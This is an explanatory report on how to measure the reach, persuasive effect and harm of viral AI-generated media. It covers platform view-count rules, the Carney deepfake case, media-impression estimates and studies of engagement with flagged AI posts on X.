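# Measuring the Reach and Harm of Viral Synthetic Media

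## What reach, effect and harm mean

Synthetic media are images, video or audio generated or substantially altered with artificial intelligence. News reports on a viral fake usually give its view count and leave readers to infer that more views mean more damage. Two cases show that this inference is unreliable. In April 2025 an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, kissing a Labour peer drew over 4 million views, yet CREST, a British research centre on security threats, found that it had little resonance outside far-right and conspiracy circles. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, had about €95 million sent abroad after a forged message and a call in the cloned voice of a well-known lawyer, fakes that had to convince only him (il Giornale, *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram*, 2026).

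### The terms

A *deepfake* is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something that person did not do or say. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) used the word more widely, for any highly realistic digital falsification. The narrower sense is more useful for measurement because it covers only media with an identifiable person who may be a victim, unlike a fake picture of a burning skyscraper. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a study by the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, separates content that AI created wholly or partly anew, such as new speech laid over an old video, from existing content that someone manipulated to change its meaning, and a deepfake can be either kind.

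An *incident* is one event in which someone used a piece of synthetic media in a way that caused or could have caused harm. It includes all copies of the media, because a clip that starts on TikTok and moves to X is counted separately on each platform. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses a stricter definition. Its note *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for events that led to harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". Under that definition, a fake that journalists expose before anyone acts on it is at most a hazard.

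A *view*, or impression, is one display of a post or one start of a video, as the platform defines it, and one person can produce many. *Reach* is the number of different people to whom a platform showed the item. *Engagement* covers visible actions on a post: likes, replies, reshares and saves. A *cascade* is the tree formed by an original post and all the reshares that descend from it. *Persuasive effect* is the only one of these terms that describes a change in viewers' minds. It is the average change in a belief, attitude or intention that comes from seeing an item, compared with not seeing it.

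Harm is the hardest of the terms to define, and two researchers could agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about whether it did any. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026), which presents a model to help fact-checkers choose which claims to check, limits harm to "objectively verifiable substantive injuries" to the interests of a person, a group or society. These include violence, damage to health, distorted public policy and business losses. A false belief alone does not qualify, nor does a passing fright. Chesney and Citron count more things as harm. Their opening example is a doctored image that appeared to show Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up the US Constitution. They count her probable anguish as harm, and also some distortion of the national debate on guns. Under Cunliffe-Jones's definition, the anguish would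 count only if it amounted to a real injury, and the distorted debate only if it led to something further, such as a changed law.

*Realised harm* is harm that someone has shown to have happened. *Potential harm* is harm that an assessor judges an item could cause. *Severity* is how bad the harm from one incident was, measured on a stated scale or by a quantity such as money lost.

### From display to harm

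People use view counts as a proxy for a sequence of events in which a platform displays an item, a person notices it, believes it and acts on the belief, and somebody comes to harm. The idea that persuasion happens in steps, and that a message can fail at any of them, is much older than social media. According to the Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in development communication, the social psychologist William McGuire split persuasion into twelve steps, which run from exposure through attention, comprehension and attitude change to memory, decision and behaviour.

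Display is the easiest link to document, at least for the platform, which holds the logs. Good evidence would count people as well as plays and would include a denominator, such as how much other material the same people saw. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, object that public debate relies on large totals without this context. They also warn against using engagement as a substitute for exposure. People like and share in public, partly thinking about how it will look, but watch mostly in private, so what they react to differs systematically from what they see.

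A view can be counted without anyone noticing the video. Greenwald and Leavitt (1984), in *Audience Involvement in Advertising*, distinguished four levels of involvement with an advertisement (preattention, focal attention, comprehension and elaboration), each of which takes more mental capacity than the one before. A video that plays while someone scrolls past may add to the view count without getting beyond preattention. Watch time is some evidence of attention, but asking people later whether they remember the clip, and what it showed, gives better evidence.

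The direct way to measure belief, too, is to ask people. Researchers can also read what people write when they share an item. This misses everyone who stays silent, but it can distinguish people who believe the item from those who don't, which a share count can't do. Some of the accounts that spread the Starmer video, for example, called it an obvious fake. Cunliffe-Jones accepts such statements and online reactions as evidence of belief. Where they are missing, the model predicts belief from features that tend to make a claim credible, including its plausibility, its emotional pull, its fit with a familiar story and the standing of its apparent source. Such a prediction is weaker evidence than observed belief.

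Most people who believe a false claim do not act on it. Cunliffe-Jones points out that they need both the capacity and the motive to act. Someone fooled by a fake aerial view of a hurricane may have no action to take. Evidence that a false belief led to an act consists of a record of the act (a bank transfer, an assault, a refused vaccine) and some reason to attribute it to the belief. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues set out how strong that reason must be. They say a claim *caused* an outcome if the false understanding it created was an essential factor, though not necessarily the only one, and *contributed* if it substantially reinforced a false understanding that in time became essential.

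Measuring harm, the last link, requires a victim and, if possible, a unit. Money is the most convenient unit, but the amount depends on what is counted. The Fideuram loss is €95 million counting everything that left the bank, and about €36 million counting only what was still missing in September 2026, the figure in Pro TV's *O bancă italiană, ținta unei fraude de 95 de milioane de euro* (2026). The OECD notes that reputational and psychological harm are harder to quantify, and lists other things worth recording, such as how many people were harmed, whether the harm can recur and whether it can be reversed.

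As an invented example of how these links combine, suppose a fake reaches a million people, half of them notice it, a tenth of those believe it, and one believer in ten thousand does something harmful because of it. The fake then leads to five harmful acts. If only one believer in a million does something harmful, the expected number drops to 0.05, and most such fakes will lead to none. Ranking fakes by reach therefore ranks them by harm only if the other fractions are roughly the same for each fake, and there is little reason to expect the same fractions for a false cancer cure and a picture of a burning supercar.

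The multiplication also assumes that each act does harm on its own, which is often false. A fake meant to swing an election or start a damaging boycott fails unless thousands of people act on it, whereas a fake that incites violence can do harm through one person. Many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story, about a child abuse ring in a Washington restaurant, and one of them attacked the place. Reach matters in such cases because a larger audience is more likely to include someone who will act. If one viewer in a million would turn violent, the chance that a story reaches at least one such viewer is about 10% with an audience of 100,000 and about 63% with an audience of a million.

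In other cases, the size of the audience hardly matters because the outcome depends on one person. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues give the example of the false theory, published in an academic journal, that HIV does not cause AIDS. Very few South Africans had heard of it in 2000, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy, with disastrous results.

### Harm that bypasses the chain

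The harms discussed so far depend on what an audience believes, but the harm from sexual deepfakes need not. Someone whose face a stranger has put into a pornographic video can suffer humiliation and fear even if every viewer knows the video is fake, and a blackmailer can do damage with a file that nobody else has seen. Wider circulation may well deepen the injury, so reach is still worth measuring. But a survey of how many viewers the video fooled would miss most of the harm, so the evidence has to come from the person shown.

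Cunliffe-Jones's model allows for a few exceptions in which a falsehood can cause harm without being believed. Its mere publication can damage a vulnerable person's mental health. A false headline can be used to infect the computer of anyone who clicks on it, whether or not they believe it. A false number can also enter an official procedure and affect the outcome without anyone judging whether it is true.

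Fraud is different because it depends heavily on belief, but it doesn't need a large audience. The Fideuram chairman believed a fraudulent request was genuine and told the finance department to arrange the transfers, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). Phone calls have no public view counts, and a fraudster who impersonates an executive has every reason to keep the audience small. Other scams run as advertisements to large audiences, and their reach matters because it gives them more chances to find a victim. In both cases, the useful records are those of banks, police forces and victims.

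Synthetic media can also do harm indirectly, by damaging trust in genuine recordings. As people learn how easily AI can fake a voice or a face, a politician caught on a real recording can call it a fake and hope to be believed. Chesney and Citron named this the "liar's dividend", and the Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* describes the same tactic in elections. Public education may make the problem worse, because it teaches people to doubt. Even a fake that fact-checkers expose within the hour and that persuades nobody could add a little to the general suspicion, and so could the exposure itself. Measuring this harm takes different evidence, on whether people who have seen fakes, or warnings about them, become more likely to reject authentic footage, and whether public figures who falsely call recordings fake escape consequences they would otherwise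 have faced.

### Three questions that look like one

Reach is how far an item spread. One could in principle count this with full access to platform logs, but duplicate uploads, automated accounts and platforms that don't share their data make it difficult in practice. The count describes only circulation. CREST calls social media data an "indicator" but not a "measure" of effects.

An item's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so a count alone cannot measure it. Suppose that 80% of the people who shared a fake about a politician say they distrust that politician. The fake may have caused their distrust, or they may have shared it because they already felt that way, in which case the figure might have been 80% without it. Nobody can observe the same person both seeing and not seeing the fake, so experimenters decide at random who sees it,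 which makes the two groups otherwise alike on average. Without an experiment, investigators have to look for similar people who did not see the item, or for a break in a trend when it appeared. If the question is why one person acted, they may have to rely on that person's own account.

The effect of a fake also depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with no fake at all gives the effect of the deception. Comparing it with the same lie told in plain text, or with an old photograph and a false caption, gives the effect of the AI, which may be much smaller. The Fideuram fraud began with a text message, which the cloned voice then confirmed. The bank's whole loss was an effect of the deception, but how much of it was due to the voice depends on whether the chairman would have sent the money because of the message alone.

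Estimating the total harm from all such incidents in a year requires knowing how many there were, including unreported ones, and how their severity varied. Even a perfect investigation of one case reveals little about that total. Famous cases are a poor sample because journalists pick them for being large or strange, companies have reasons to keep quiet about being robbed, and many people whose faces appear in sexual fakes never go to the police. This causes *selection bias*, which is error that arises because the cases studied are not typical of all cases. It can make an estimate too high or too low, because known cases are probably worse than average but certainly fewer than the true number of incidents.

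Potential harm is also hard to add up. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026) proposes a way to rate false claims during disasters that scores how believable a claim is separately from how harmful it would be. Raters judge harmfulness on the assumption that the audience already believes the claim. That is a sensible way to decide which rumour to correct first, but a hundred fakes with high harmfulness scores might have hurt nobody. The scores could not go into a yearly total until someone had estimated how often belief, action and injury followed. Such a total would still omit the liar's dividend, which comes from the accumulation of fakes rather than from any single incident.

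## What view counts do and do not count

Each platform sets its own rule for what counts as a view, and since 2024 those rules have become looser and more alike. None of the five platforms below now states a minimum watch time for its public counter, so swiping a video away at once can add as much to the count as watching it to the end.

### What each platform counts

| Platform | What adds a view | Repeat views | Number of different people |
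|---|---|---|---|
| X | A logged-in user views a post | Count | No public figure |
| TikTok | No published rule for the public counter | Unclear | No public figure |
| YouTube | The first frame plays, even by autoplay | Count | Estimate, for the channel's owner |
| Facebook | A video plays, or a photo or text post is on screen | Count | Figure for the owner; public only for the 20 most viewed US posts each quarter |
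| Instagram | Content starts to play or appears on screen | Count | Estimate, for the account's owner |

X counts views of a post, not of any video in it, so a user who reads the caption and scrolls on adds as much to the count as one who watches the clip. According to X's *About view counts*, someone who looks at a post on the web and then on a phone adds two views, and authors add to their own counts by looking at their own posts. X tells users that the number shows the "reach" of a post but acknowledges that not all views are unique.

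YouTube has the newest rule. Since 24 August 2026 it has counted a view from the first frame in every format, even when a long video starts automatically because the user's pointer rested on the thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). Shorts, YouTube's vertical clips, moved to this rule in March 2025. Tubefilter (2025), a trade site about online video, reported that people previously had to watch a Short for a few seconds. YouTube still records the old kind of view, now called an "engaged view", but the public sees only the looser number, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Changes How It Counts Views On Long-Form & Live*. Older videos kept their totals, according to the advertising trade publication PPC Land, and nothing in their records marks the change. Outsiders cannot convert old counts into new ones because YouTube never published the old threshold for ordinary videos. The 30 seconds that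 people often quote comes from its rules for advertisements.

Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, define a view the same way. Instagram adopted the definition in 2024, and Tubefilter's *Views, views, views* (2024) describes it as one view each time a piece of content starts to play or appears on a screen. Facebook followed that November. Meta's *Introducing Views to simplify content distribution metrics* (2024) gives the example of a person who looks at the same photo three times in a day, who counted once under the old "impressions" metric and now counts three times. Meta's quarterly *Widely Viewed Content Report*, which lists the most popular Facebook content in the United States, uses a stricter definition that requires an item to fill at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second. The report also counts "viewers", meaning different accounts.

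TikTok's public counter is the hardest to interpret. TikTok's codebook for researchers defines the view count as the total number of views, which is circular. For advertisers, TikTok's *Video play metrics* defines a video view more precisely as a play that has started, excluding replays. But PPC Land, citing TechCrunch, describes TikTok as a platform that counts replays. The public documents do not establish whether one person watching a clip five times adds one view or five.

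Platforms provide better audience data than view counts, but mostly to the uploader, so the person who posted a deepfake usually has the best information about its audience. Instagram gives account holders an estimate of how many different users saw a reel and a "skip rate", the percentage of initial views that ended within three seconds, according to Meta's *Instagram Media Insights*. A researcher with the skip rate could discount those brief views. YouTube also estimates unique viewers, for periods of up to 90 days. For Shorts, it bases the estimate on engaged views, which leaves out people who swiped straight past, according to YouTube's *Understand your unique viewers data*.

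### Adding counts across platforms

Suppose a fake clip starts playing as a Short in a woman's YouTube feed and she swipes it away. Later she scrolls past a post with the same clip on X, first on her laptop and then on her phone, and it plays for a second on Instagram before she moves on. A man watches the whole clip once on YouTube. An article that added up the platforms' view counts would report five views, although only two people were shown the clip and only one of them watched it.

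Adding up an item's view counts across platforms gives a misleading total because some people see it on more than one platform, and no platform can identify which of its users did. Platforms also define views differently. X counts each time a post is displayed, while TikTok counts each time a video starts, so comparing the two counts doesn't reliably show where a fake was viewed more.

*Instagram API Updates for Partnerships, Metrics, Collaboration, and Engagement* (Mallah, 2026) explains that the view total in the Instagram app combines views on Instagram, views of the same item crossposted to Facebook, and paid views. Adding the Facebook figure to this total therefore counts the Facebook views twice. The April 2026 update also changed one of the data fields through which outside software reads view counts, so that it now returns the combined figure for crossposted videos. A data series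 that spans the change may mix two measures under one name.

### The Carney video

An AI-generated video of the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, shows how these problems affect a real estimate. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online deception, traced it in *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X*, published in June 2025. The maker replaced the words in footage of Carney's 27 March speech about American tariffs, so that he seemed to announce that the government would phase out older cars. The clip went viral on TikTok the day before the federal election of 28 April. It carried a label saying it was AI-generated and a watermark from the tool that made the voice.

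The original TikTok video had more than 2 million views when DFRLab looked into it, and an archived copy showed over 37,000 likes and 83,000 shares. DFRLab also cites a report by the broadcaster Radio-Canada of more than 3 million views in a single day. The two view counts may have been taken at different times, but nobody outside TikTok can check because the company has since removed the video and suspended the account. Four posts with other versions of the clip were still up when DFRLab wrote about it.

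DFRLab found eighteen posts with the video on X. One had about 2.4 million views and another about 1.5 million. The video also reached Facebook and Instagram, where DFRLab found one copy with nearly 19,000 views and said the total reach was hard to assess. The false claim then spread without the footage. An American commentator with almost 200,000 followers repeated it as fact on TikTok and drew almost 4 million views, and another user's retelling drew about 2.7 million.

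The TikTok original, the two large X posts and the one video on Meta's platforms total about 5.9 million views, or 6.9 million using Radio-Canada's figure for the original. Adding the two retellings brings the total to between 12.6 and 13.6 million. The retellings contain no synthetic media, so their views add to the reach of the lie but not of the fake, though their audience may never have heard the lie otherwise. None of these totals includes the other sixteen posts on X, the four surviving TikTok copies or anything else on Facebook and Instagram.

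Which views count depends on the harm being measured as well as on the posts chosen. Both large X posts date from 4 May, six days after Canadians voted, so about two thirds of the 5.9 million views could not have affected the election. DFRLab thinks alarmed American users, who could not vote in the election, helped spread the video. Only the platforms know how many of the earlier views came from Canada. The later views would count toward a different harm, such as lasting confusion about Canadian car policy.

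Many of the X posts acquired Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and other users rate before X shows them publicly. Only one of the two large posts also carried X's own "manipulated media" label. The view count combines people who saw the post before the note appeared with people who saw both together, an important difference when estimating how many people were deceived.

### Errors in both directions

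Views overstate the number of people an item reached, for several reasons besides repeat viewing. One is automated accounts, which CREST warns are present on many platforms in large numbers and can inflate engagement figures. Platforms try to filter them out. YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* says YouTube may slow, freeze or change a count while it checks that the views came from people, and that it discards playbacks such as one user streaming the same video in several tabs. PPC Land reports that roughly 2 billion views disappeared from the YouTube channels of three record companies in December 2012. The Daily Dot attributed the drop to a crackdown on fake views, while Billboard attributed most of it to YouTube no longer counting videos that had left the channels. X's page on view counts doesn't mention any filter.

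Paid promotion also raises the count. According to Google's *About YouTube ads and view metrics*, YouTube's public view count includes views of a video as an advertisement. These views belong in an estimate of exposure because the video was actually displayed, but a large count doesn't show that people chose to pass the item on. The count also includes people who came to mock or debunk the fake, some of them through links in fact-checks.

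View counts also miss many viewings. Each count covers one upload, so a total leaves out any copies the investigator did not find, and when a post is removed, its counter disappears too. A clip forwarded in a private message usually has no public counter. The 83,000 shares of the Carney video are clicks on TikTok's share button and do not show how many recipients opened the clip. X does not count views by logged-out users or views of posts embedded in other websites, so a newspaper that embeds a fake in an article can show it to many readers without adding to the count. Platform figures also leave out television broadcasts of a fake and additional people watching on the same phone.

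A single post's view count is roughly an upper limit on the number of people who saw it on that platform. The sum of the known counts for a whole incident could be far larger than the number of people reached, because of repeat views and overlapping audiences, or smaller, because it leaves out copies that haven't been found.

### Media impressions

Some estimates measure news coverage instead of using platform counters. To calculate "media impressions", an analyst lists the outlets that reported an event and adds up the sizes of their audiences. In *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026), Resemble AI, which sells software for generating and detecting synthetic media, counted 1,567 separate deepfake incidents in 2025 and attributed 296.4 billion media impressions to them. That is about 189 million per incident and about 36 for every person alive.

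Resemble AI describes this as an audience "roughly 37 times the global internet population", but 296.4 billion divided by 37 is 8 billion, which is about the population of the whole world, including people who are not online. The larger problem is what the number measures. Resemble AI's public summary leaves the method to the full report, which it emails on request. But the summary does state that a single outlet covered 81% of the incidents, and that these incidents averaged 112 million impressions each. It is hard to see how one outlet's story could produce 112 million impressions unless the analyst credited the story with the outlet's whole audience. On that method, an article that 20,000 people open on a site with 112 million visitors counts as 112 million impressions.

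The single-outlet incidents account for about 142 billion impressions, nearly half the total. For incidents with several outlets, the sum also counts twice anyone who reads two of them. Resemble AI reports that incidents with five or more sources had an average reach 13.4 times that of single-source ones. Adding up outlets' audiences makes reach rise almost automatically with the number of outlets, so the comparison provides little information about the fakes.

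Even if the arithmetic were corrected, the figure would measure the audience for news about fakes. Most of the articles presumably told readers that the item was false, and many need not have shown it. Resemble AI attributes 22.1 billion impressions to sexual abuse material involving children and 37.9 billion to intimate images made or shared without consent, but these numbers don't measure how often the images were displayed. Corporate fraud gets 8.5 billion, although such frauds usually target a few employees. The Fideuram fraud needed only one man to believe a cloned voice, but it would have a high count because newspapers in several countries covered it.

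Resemble AI has a partial defence for one category, attacks on brands and reputations, which account for 156.3 billion of the impressions. It argues that in these attacks "coverage is the whole point". A company that has to deny a fake in the press may well suffer from the coverage itself, but the relevant number would be how many people read the coverage and thought worse of the company.

### Inferring views from reshares

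Shares may be an unreliable way to estimate a missing view count, because the number of views per share can vary widely. In the Carney case, the TikTok original had about 24 views per share, or 36 using Radio-Canada's figure. The commentator's retelling, with almost 4 million views and just over 50,000 shares, had nearly 80. Both were videos on the same platform about the same false claim, a few days apart.

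In *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility*, Han, Turrini and colleagues (2025) analysed about 114 million English-language retweets about COVID-19 from March 2020 to February 2023. By "visibility" they mean changes in users' follower counts. They did not measure views or try to infer them.

Han and colleagues sorted retweets by the scientific credibility of the websites they linked to and picked out accounts that dealt almost entirely in one kind of content. Accounts that shared factual material gained followers fastest around big events, such as the first vaccine authorisation in the United States, while accounts that shared misleading material tended to grow faster the rest of the time. To test whether the pattern of retweets could reproduce this growth, they simulated information spreading through the retweet network like an infection,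 and assumed that a fixed fraction of the followers of the people it reached would start following the source.

The simulation followed the general trends for factual and misleading accounts. It consistently underestimated growth for a third group, whose content was satirical, political or otherwise hard to classify, and it became less reliable from 2022, as interest in the pandemic faded. The fit is also less impressive than it looks, because Han and colleagues refitted the infection rate to the data in each time window. They used the same rate for all three groups, however, so the differences between the groups had to come from the retweets. They make no causal claim, since their data recorded an account's followers only when the account was active, on average about every 19 days.

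The study is evidence that resharing and follower growth are correlated for large groups over months. Many followers never see a given post. A journalist could not use the study to estimate how many views a video with 83,000 shares received.

### What data researchers can get

Researchers who want more than the public counters need the platforms' cooperation. *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026) reports that X and Meta have cut back academic access and describes TikTok as more permissive. TikTok's research API lets approved researchers' software request data directly. According to TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the API allows 1,000 requests a day, enough for up to 100,000 videos or comments, and is closed to creators, advertisers and commercial users. New videos take up to 48 hours to enter the system, and view counts can take up to ten days to update. If a fake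 draws most of its audience in a day or two, the API could therefore show a badly outdated number for as long as the story is news.

Bai and Gu also tested the API's accuracy. They compared its data on 6,373 videos, posted between 2020 and 2022 by 14 popular comedians in Britain and the United States, with figures from a commercial analytics service and from manual collection. The API gave systematically lower view counts than manual collection, but higher counts of comments and shares, so views per share calculated from the API would be too low. The ten-day delay is an unlikely explanation, because even the newest videos were more than a year old when Bai and Gu queried the API. The commercial service was not a reliable alternative either, because it closed during the project and several creators' data was lost. The sample was narrow, and the errors for political fakes might be larger or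 smaller.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can require very large online platforms to give "vetted" researchers internal data for studying systemic risks in the European Union. The Act also requires these platforms to give researchers who meet certain conditions access to publicly available data. Bai and Gu note that applicants for vetted status must show an affiliation with a recognised academic or non-profit institution, so freelance journalists and independent researchers have to find a partner. CREST argues that the regulators responsible for this law and for Britain's Online Safety Act have failed to secure the data needed for consistent comparison over time.

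Internal platform data could show much that public counters do not, such as how many different accounts saw an item, in which countries, for how long, and whether before or after a correction. Without such data, investigators depend on what companies volunteer. Meta's list of widely viewed content gives both views and viewers, but only for the top 20 posts in the United States each quarter, and a Facebook video with 19,000 views would have far too few to be included. The European route to data access would not easily have helped with the Carney video either, because a researcher would have had to tie the request to a risk inside the European Union, and the election was in Canada.

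## Engagement with flagged AI-generated posts

The view count of a single fake is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the views that other false posts get. Researchers who study X can make that comparison with Community Notes, because X publishes the notes and their ratings, and each note on a misleading post shows that at least one user disputed it.

### How much more engagement AI fakes get

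Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analysed 82,076 misleading posts that appeared on X between January 2023 and January 2025. Each had at least one note that raters had found helpful, which X requires before it shows a note to everyone. The researchers used Gemma 3, a Google language model, to identify the notes that referred to AI-generated content. These notes were attached to 6,024 posts, or 7.3% of the total. The other 76,052 posts, which were misleading in some other way, were the comparison group.

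The AI-generated posts averaged 2.8 million impressions, 40.19% more than the 2.0 million for the other posts. They also had 47.82% more likes and 16.90% more reposts. But the two groups differed in ways that affect engagement. AI posts contained video more often (33% against 26%) and were almost twice as likely to be about entertainment. They also tended to come from accounts with fewer followers, which should have lowered their engagement.

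To allow for such differences, Drolsbach and colleagues fitted a regression model to each of the three counts. Each model multiplies a baseline by a factor for each feature of a post, such as its topic or whether it contains a video. The factor for AI generation compares AI posts with other misleading posts that are alike in topic, tone, type of media, month, rated harm and believability, and the author's followers, account age and verification. With these controls, the gap in impressions fell from 40.19% to 12.28% and the gap in likes from 47.82% to 19.25%. The gap in reposts changed little, from 16.90% to 15.91%.

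More than two thirds of the gap in impressions therefore came from differences in what the posts were about and who posted them. The remaining 12.28% drops to about 10% if the analysis uses only the posts that Gemma 3 classified with high confidence. It rises to about 20% if the statistical model also accounts for whether note writers ticked a box for manipulated media.

The adjustment for followers is also crude. The model measures followers in units of the sample's standard deviation, about 7 million, so it predicts only about 3% more impressions for an account with a million followers than for one with 10,000. Since AI posts came from smaller accounts, a finer adjustment might well widen the gap.

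These figures are all averages, which a few posts with very high impressions can dominate. Among AI posts, the standard deviation of impressions was more than three times the mean. About a hundred posts with 50 million impressions each would account for the whole raw gap between the groups, so the typical AI fake may have had no more viewers than the typical miscaptioned photograph.

In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) measured how often fakes rank among the posts with the most engagement. Their dataset, CONVEX, released in April 2026, contains about 150,000 pairs of a post and a note about its image or video. Unlike Drolsbach and colleagues, they included notes that never became public. They used keywords and Gemma 3 to label each pair as *miscaptioned* (real footage in a false context), *edited* or *AI-generated*. When they checked 600 pairs by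 hand, they agreed with the labels on 91% of the AI images and 87% of the AI videos.

In this study, a post is viral if its reposts, likes and replies together put it in the top 1% for its month, with images and videos ranked separately. A category's *virality share* is its proportion of the viral posts divided by its proportion of all the flagged posts. A value of 1 means the category's posts go viral at the same rate as flagged posts overall. The average virality share was 1.56 for AI-generated images and 1.25 for AI-generated videos, compared with 0.91 for miscaptioned images and 0.97 for miscaptioned videos.

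AI-generated images made up 16.3% of flagged images. Multiplying that share by 1.56 gives 25.4%, so roughly a quarter of the viral flagged images were AI-generated. The same calculation for videos, 12.8% times 1.25, gives 16%. These results are approximate because the virality multipliers, 1.56 and 1.25, are averages of monthly ratios, while the 16.3% and 12.8% cover the whole period.

The ratio is based on small numbers. CONVEX has about 2,000 image pairs a month, so the top 1% is about 20. About five of those would be AI-generated, compared with about three if AI images were represented in proportion to their share of all the pairs. Any one flagged AI image is also unlikely to go viral. Since only 1% of flagged posts count as viral, a virality share of 1.56 means that about 1.56% of flagged AI images did.

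### Likes, reposts and rated harm

Chrysidis and colleagues also compared the kinds of engagement that posts attract. They measured likes, reposts and replies in standard deviations from each month's average, then scored each post by adding its values for reposts and replies and subtracting twice its value for likes. AI-generated posts scored lower than miscaptioned ones, meaning that they drew more likes relative to reposts and replies. They conclude that likes, which they call passive engagement, drive the spread of AI content more than active discussion does.

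The first half of that conclusion is well supported, because the same pattern appears in the other dataset. Drolsbach and colleagues' averages work out to 8.8 likes per repost for AI posts and 7.0 for the rest. It is less clear whether likes drive the spread. A like doesn't pass a post on, although X's ranking system may show well-liked posts to more people. CONVEX has no data on how users came to see a post.

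The finding also affects how to read the virality share. Likes far outnumber reposts, so a total of likes, reposts and replies mostly measures likes. Any category that attracts many likes will be over-represented among the "viral" posts, even if people rarely pass it on.

This matters for measuring harm because likes and reposts relate to harm differently. Drolsbach and colleagues had Gemma 3 rate every post as low, medium or high in harmfulness and in believability. They defined harmfulness as the post's potential to cause real-world damage, especially if people believe it and act on it. The table below shows how engagement differed between posts with higher ratings and otherwise similar posts rated low. The estimates come from the version of the model limited to high-confidence classifications.

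| Rating, compared with low | Impressions | Likes | Reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium harm | −8% | −18% | +7% |
| High harm | −8% | −12% | +49% |
| Medium believability | −16% | −22% | −11% |
| High believability | −9% | −16% | No clear difference |

Posts rated highly harmful had slightly fewer impressions than posts rated low in harm, but about 50% more reposts. Posts rated more believable also had fewer impressions. Ranking misleading posts by views would therefore tend to put the harmful ones a little too low, while ranking them by reposts would tend to put them higher. People may repost alarming claims to warn others or denounce the claims, or X may show such posts to fewer people, but the study was not designed to test either explanation.

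The 8% difference in impressions is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between posts, so view counts carry very little information about rated harm, and a low count is not a sign of danger. The table also covers misleading posts in general, more than nine in ten of which were not AI-generated, and the model uses the same factors for harm and believability in AI-generated and other posts. The results therefore can't show whether harmful deepfakes in particular get fewer views than harmless ones.

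AI-generated posts were rated less harmful and less believable than other misleading posts. Gemma 3 placed 77% of them in the lowest believability category, against 62% of the others. Drolsbach and colleagues nonetheless suggest that the virality of AI content points to "underlying persuasive properties". Their data support this only weakly, because people can like or repost a fake they recognise as fake, and the study did not measure what viewers believed.

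All these results depend on a language model's ratings, so Drolsbach and colleagues had people check them. Three trained coders looked at 100 pairs of posts, each pairing a post that Gemma 3 had rated high on harm with one it had rated low, and picked the more harmful of the two. Their choices matched the model's ratings 98% of the time on average, compared with 83% for believability. This test is easier than the model's task because it leaves out the medium category, which held about two thirds of the posts for harm. Gemma 3 had also been told that every post was misleading when it rated believability, which may have made its ratings lower than an ordinary user's would be.

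An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023), found a different pattern for reposts. They analysed 13,732 misleading tweets from the pilot phase of Community Notes, in 2021 and early 2022. Note writers also marked whether each tweet was believable and whether it might cause considerable harm. Believable tweets had 217% more retweets than the rest, and harmful ones had 41% fewer. In the later study, harmful posts had more reposts, and believable posts had fewer or about the same number.

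The reversal may come from the use of different raters. Note writers found 94% of the tweets believable, whereas Gemma 3 put only 37% of the later posts above the lowest category. It may also come from changes in the platform or from the choice of posts, since the later study included only posts with a note rated helpful. Rating the same posts in both ways would help to separate these explanations. Until then, the direction of the link between reposts and harm is unsettled. The evidence that harmful posts get slightly fewer views comes only from the later study, because the earlier one did not measure impressions.

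### Deepfakes around the 2024 US election

The third dataset comes from *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gathered 414 items from an academic database of political deepfakes, fact-checking organisations and Google alerts for the word "deepfake", rather than relying on Community Notes. They dropped 106 items from outside the study period of May to December 2024, 59 that were no longer online, 16 from ordinary websites and 2 from platforms with hardly any deepfakes. Of the remaining 231, 169 were images.

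The researchers recorded each deepfake once, even if it had appeared on several platforms, and took its engagement figures from the platform where it was still accessible. This avoids double counting but can badly understate a fake's audience. If X had removed a clip with 5 million views and a copy with 10,000 views survived on Instagram, the dataset would contain only the smaller number. Another 45 deepfakes disappeared before the researchers could collect their engagement figures, leaving 186 for that part of the analysis.

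The main question was whether deepfakes and engagement with them increased before major political events. Deepfakes from the week before any of 21 such events averaged 34,193 likes, compared with 16,740 for the rest. They also averaged more views (3.6 million compared with 1.5 million), but of the five engagement measures, only the difference in likes was statistically significant.

Much of the apparent link between deepfakes and events comes from a single week. Of the 231 deepfakes, 149 appeared on six days between 14 and 20 August 2024, around the start of the Democratic National Convention on 19 August. The convention could have caused this burst, but so could a new image tool or a news article that collected many examples. Contrary to the general pattern, deepfakes from the week ending on 21 August, which the study wrongly treats as the convention's first day, averaged 22,809 likes, compared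 with 60,978 for those from the rest of the period.

Postiglione and colleagues had no comparison group of genuine posts. Political posts of all kinds probably get more likes in the days before a debate or a convention, so the study can't show that deepfakes benefit more from such events than ordinary campaign material does.

### Who notices, and what disappears

All three datasets consist of posts that somebody noticed, and popular posts are much more likely to be noticed. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026. They divided the posts into fifths by number of likes. In the bottom fifth (median 161 likes), 1.2% of posts had a note of any kind, compared with 34.4% in the top fifth (median 36,039 likes). The share with a publicly displayed note rose from 0.1% to 6.2%. The contrast may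 be even greater among all posts on X, because every post in this sample had already prompted at least one reader to ask about it.

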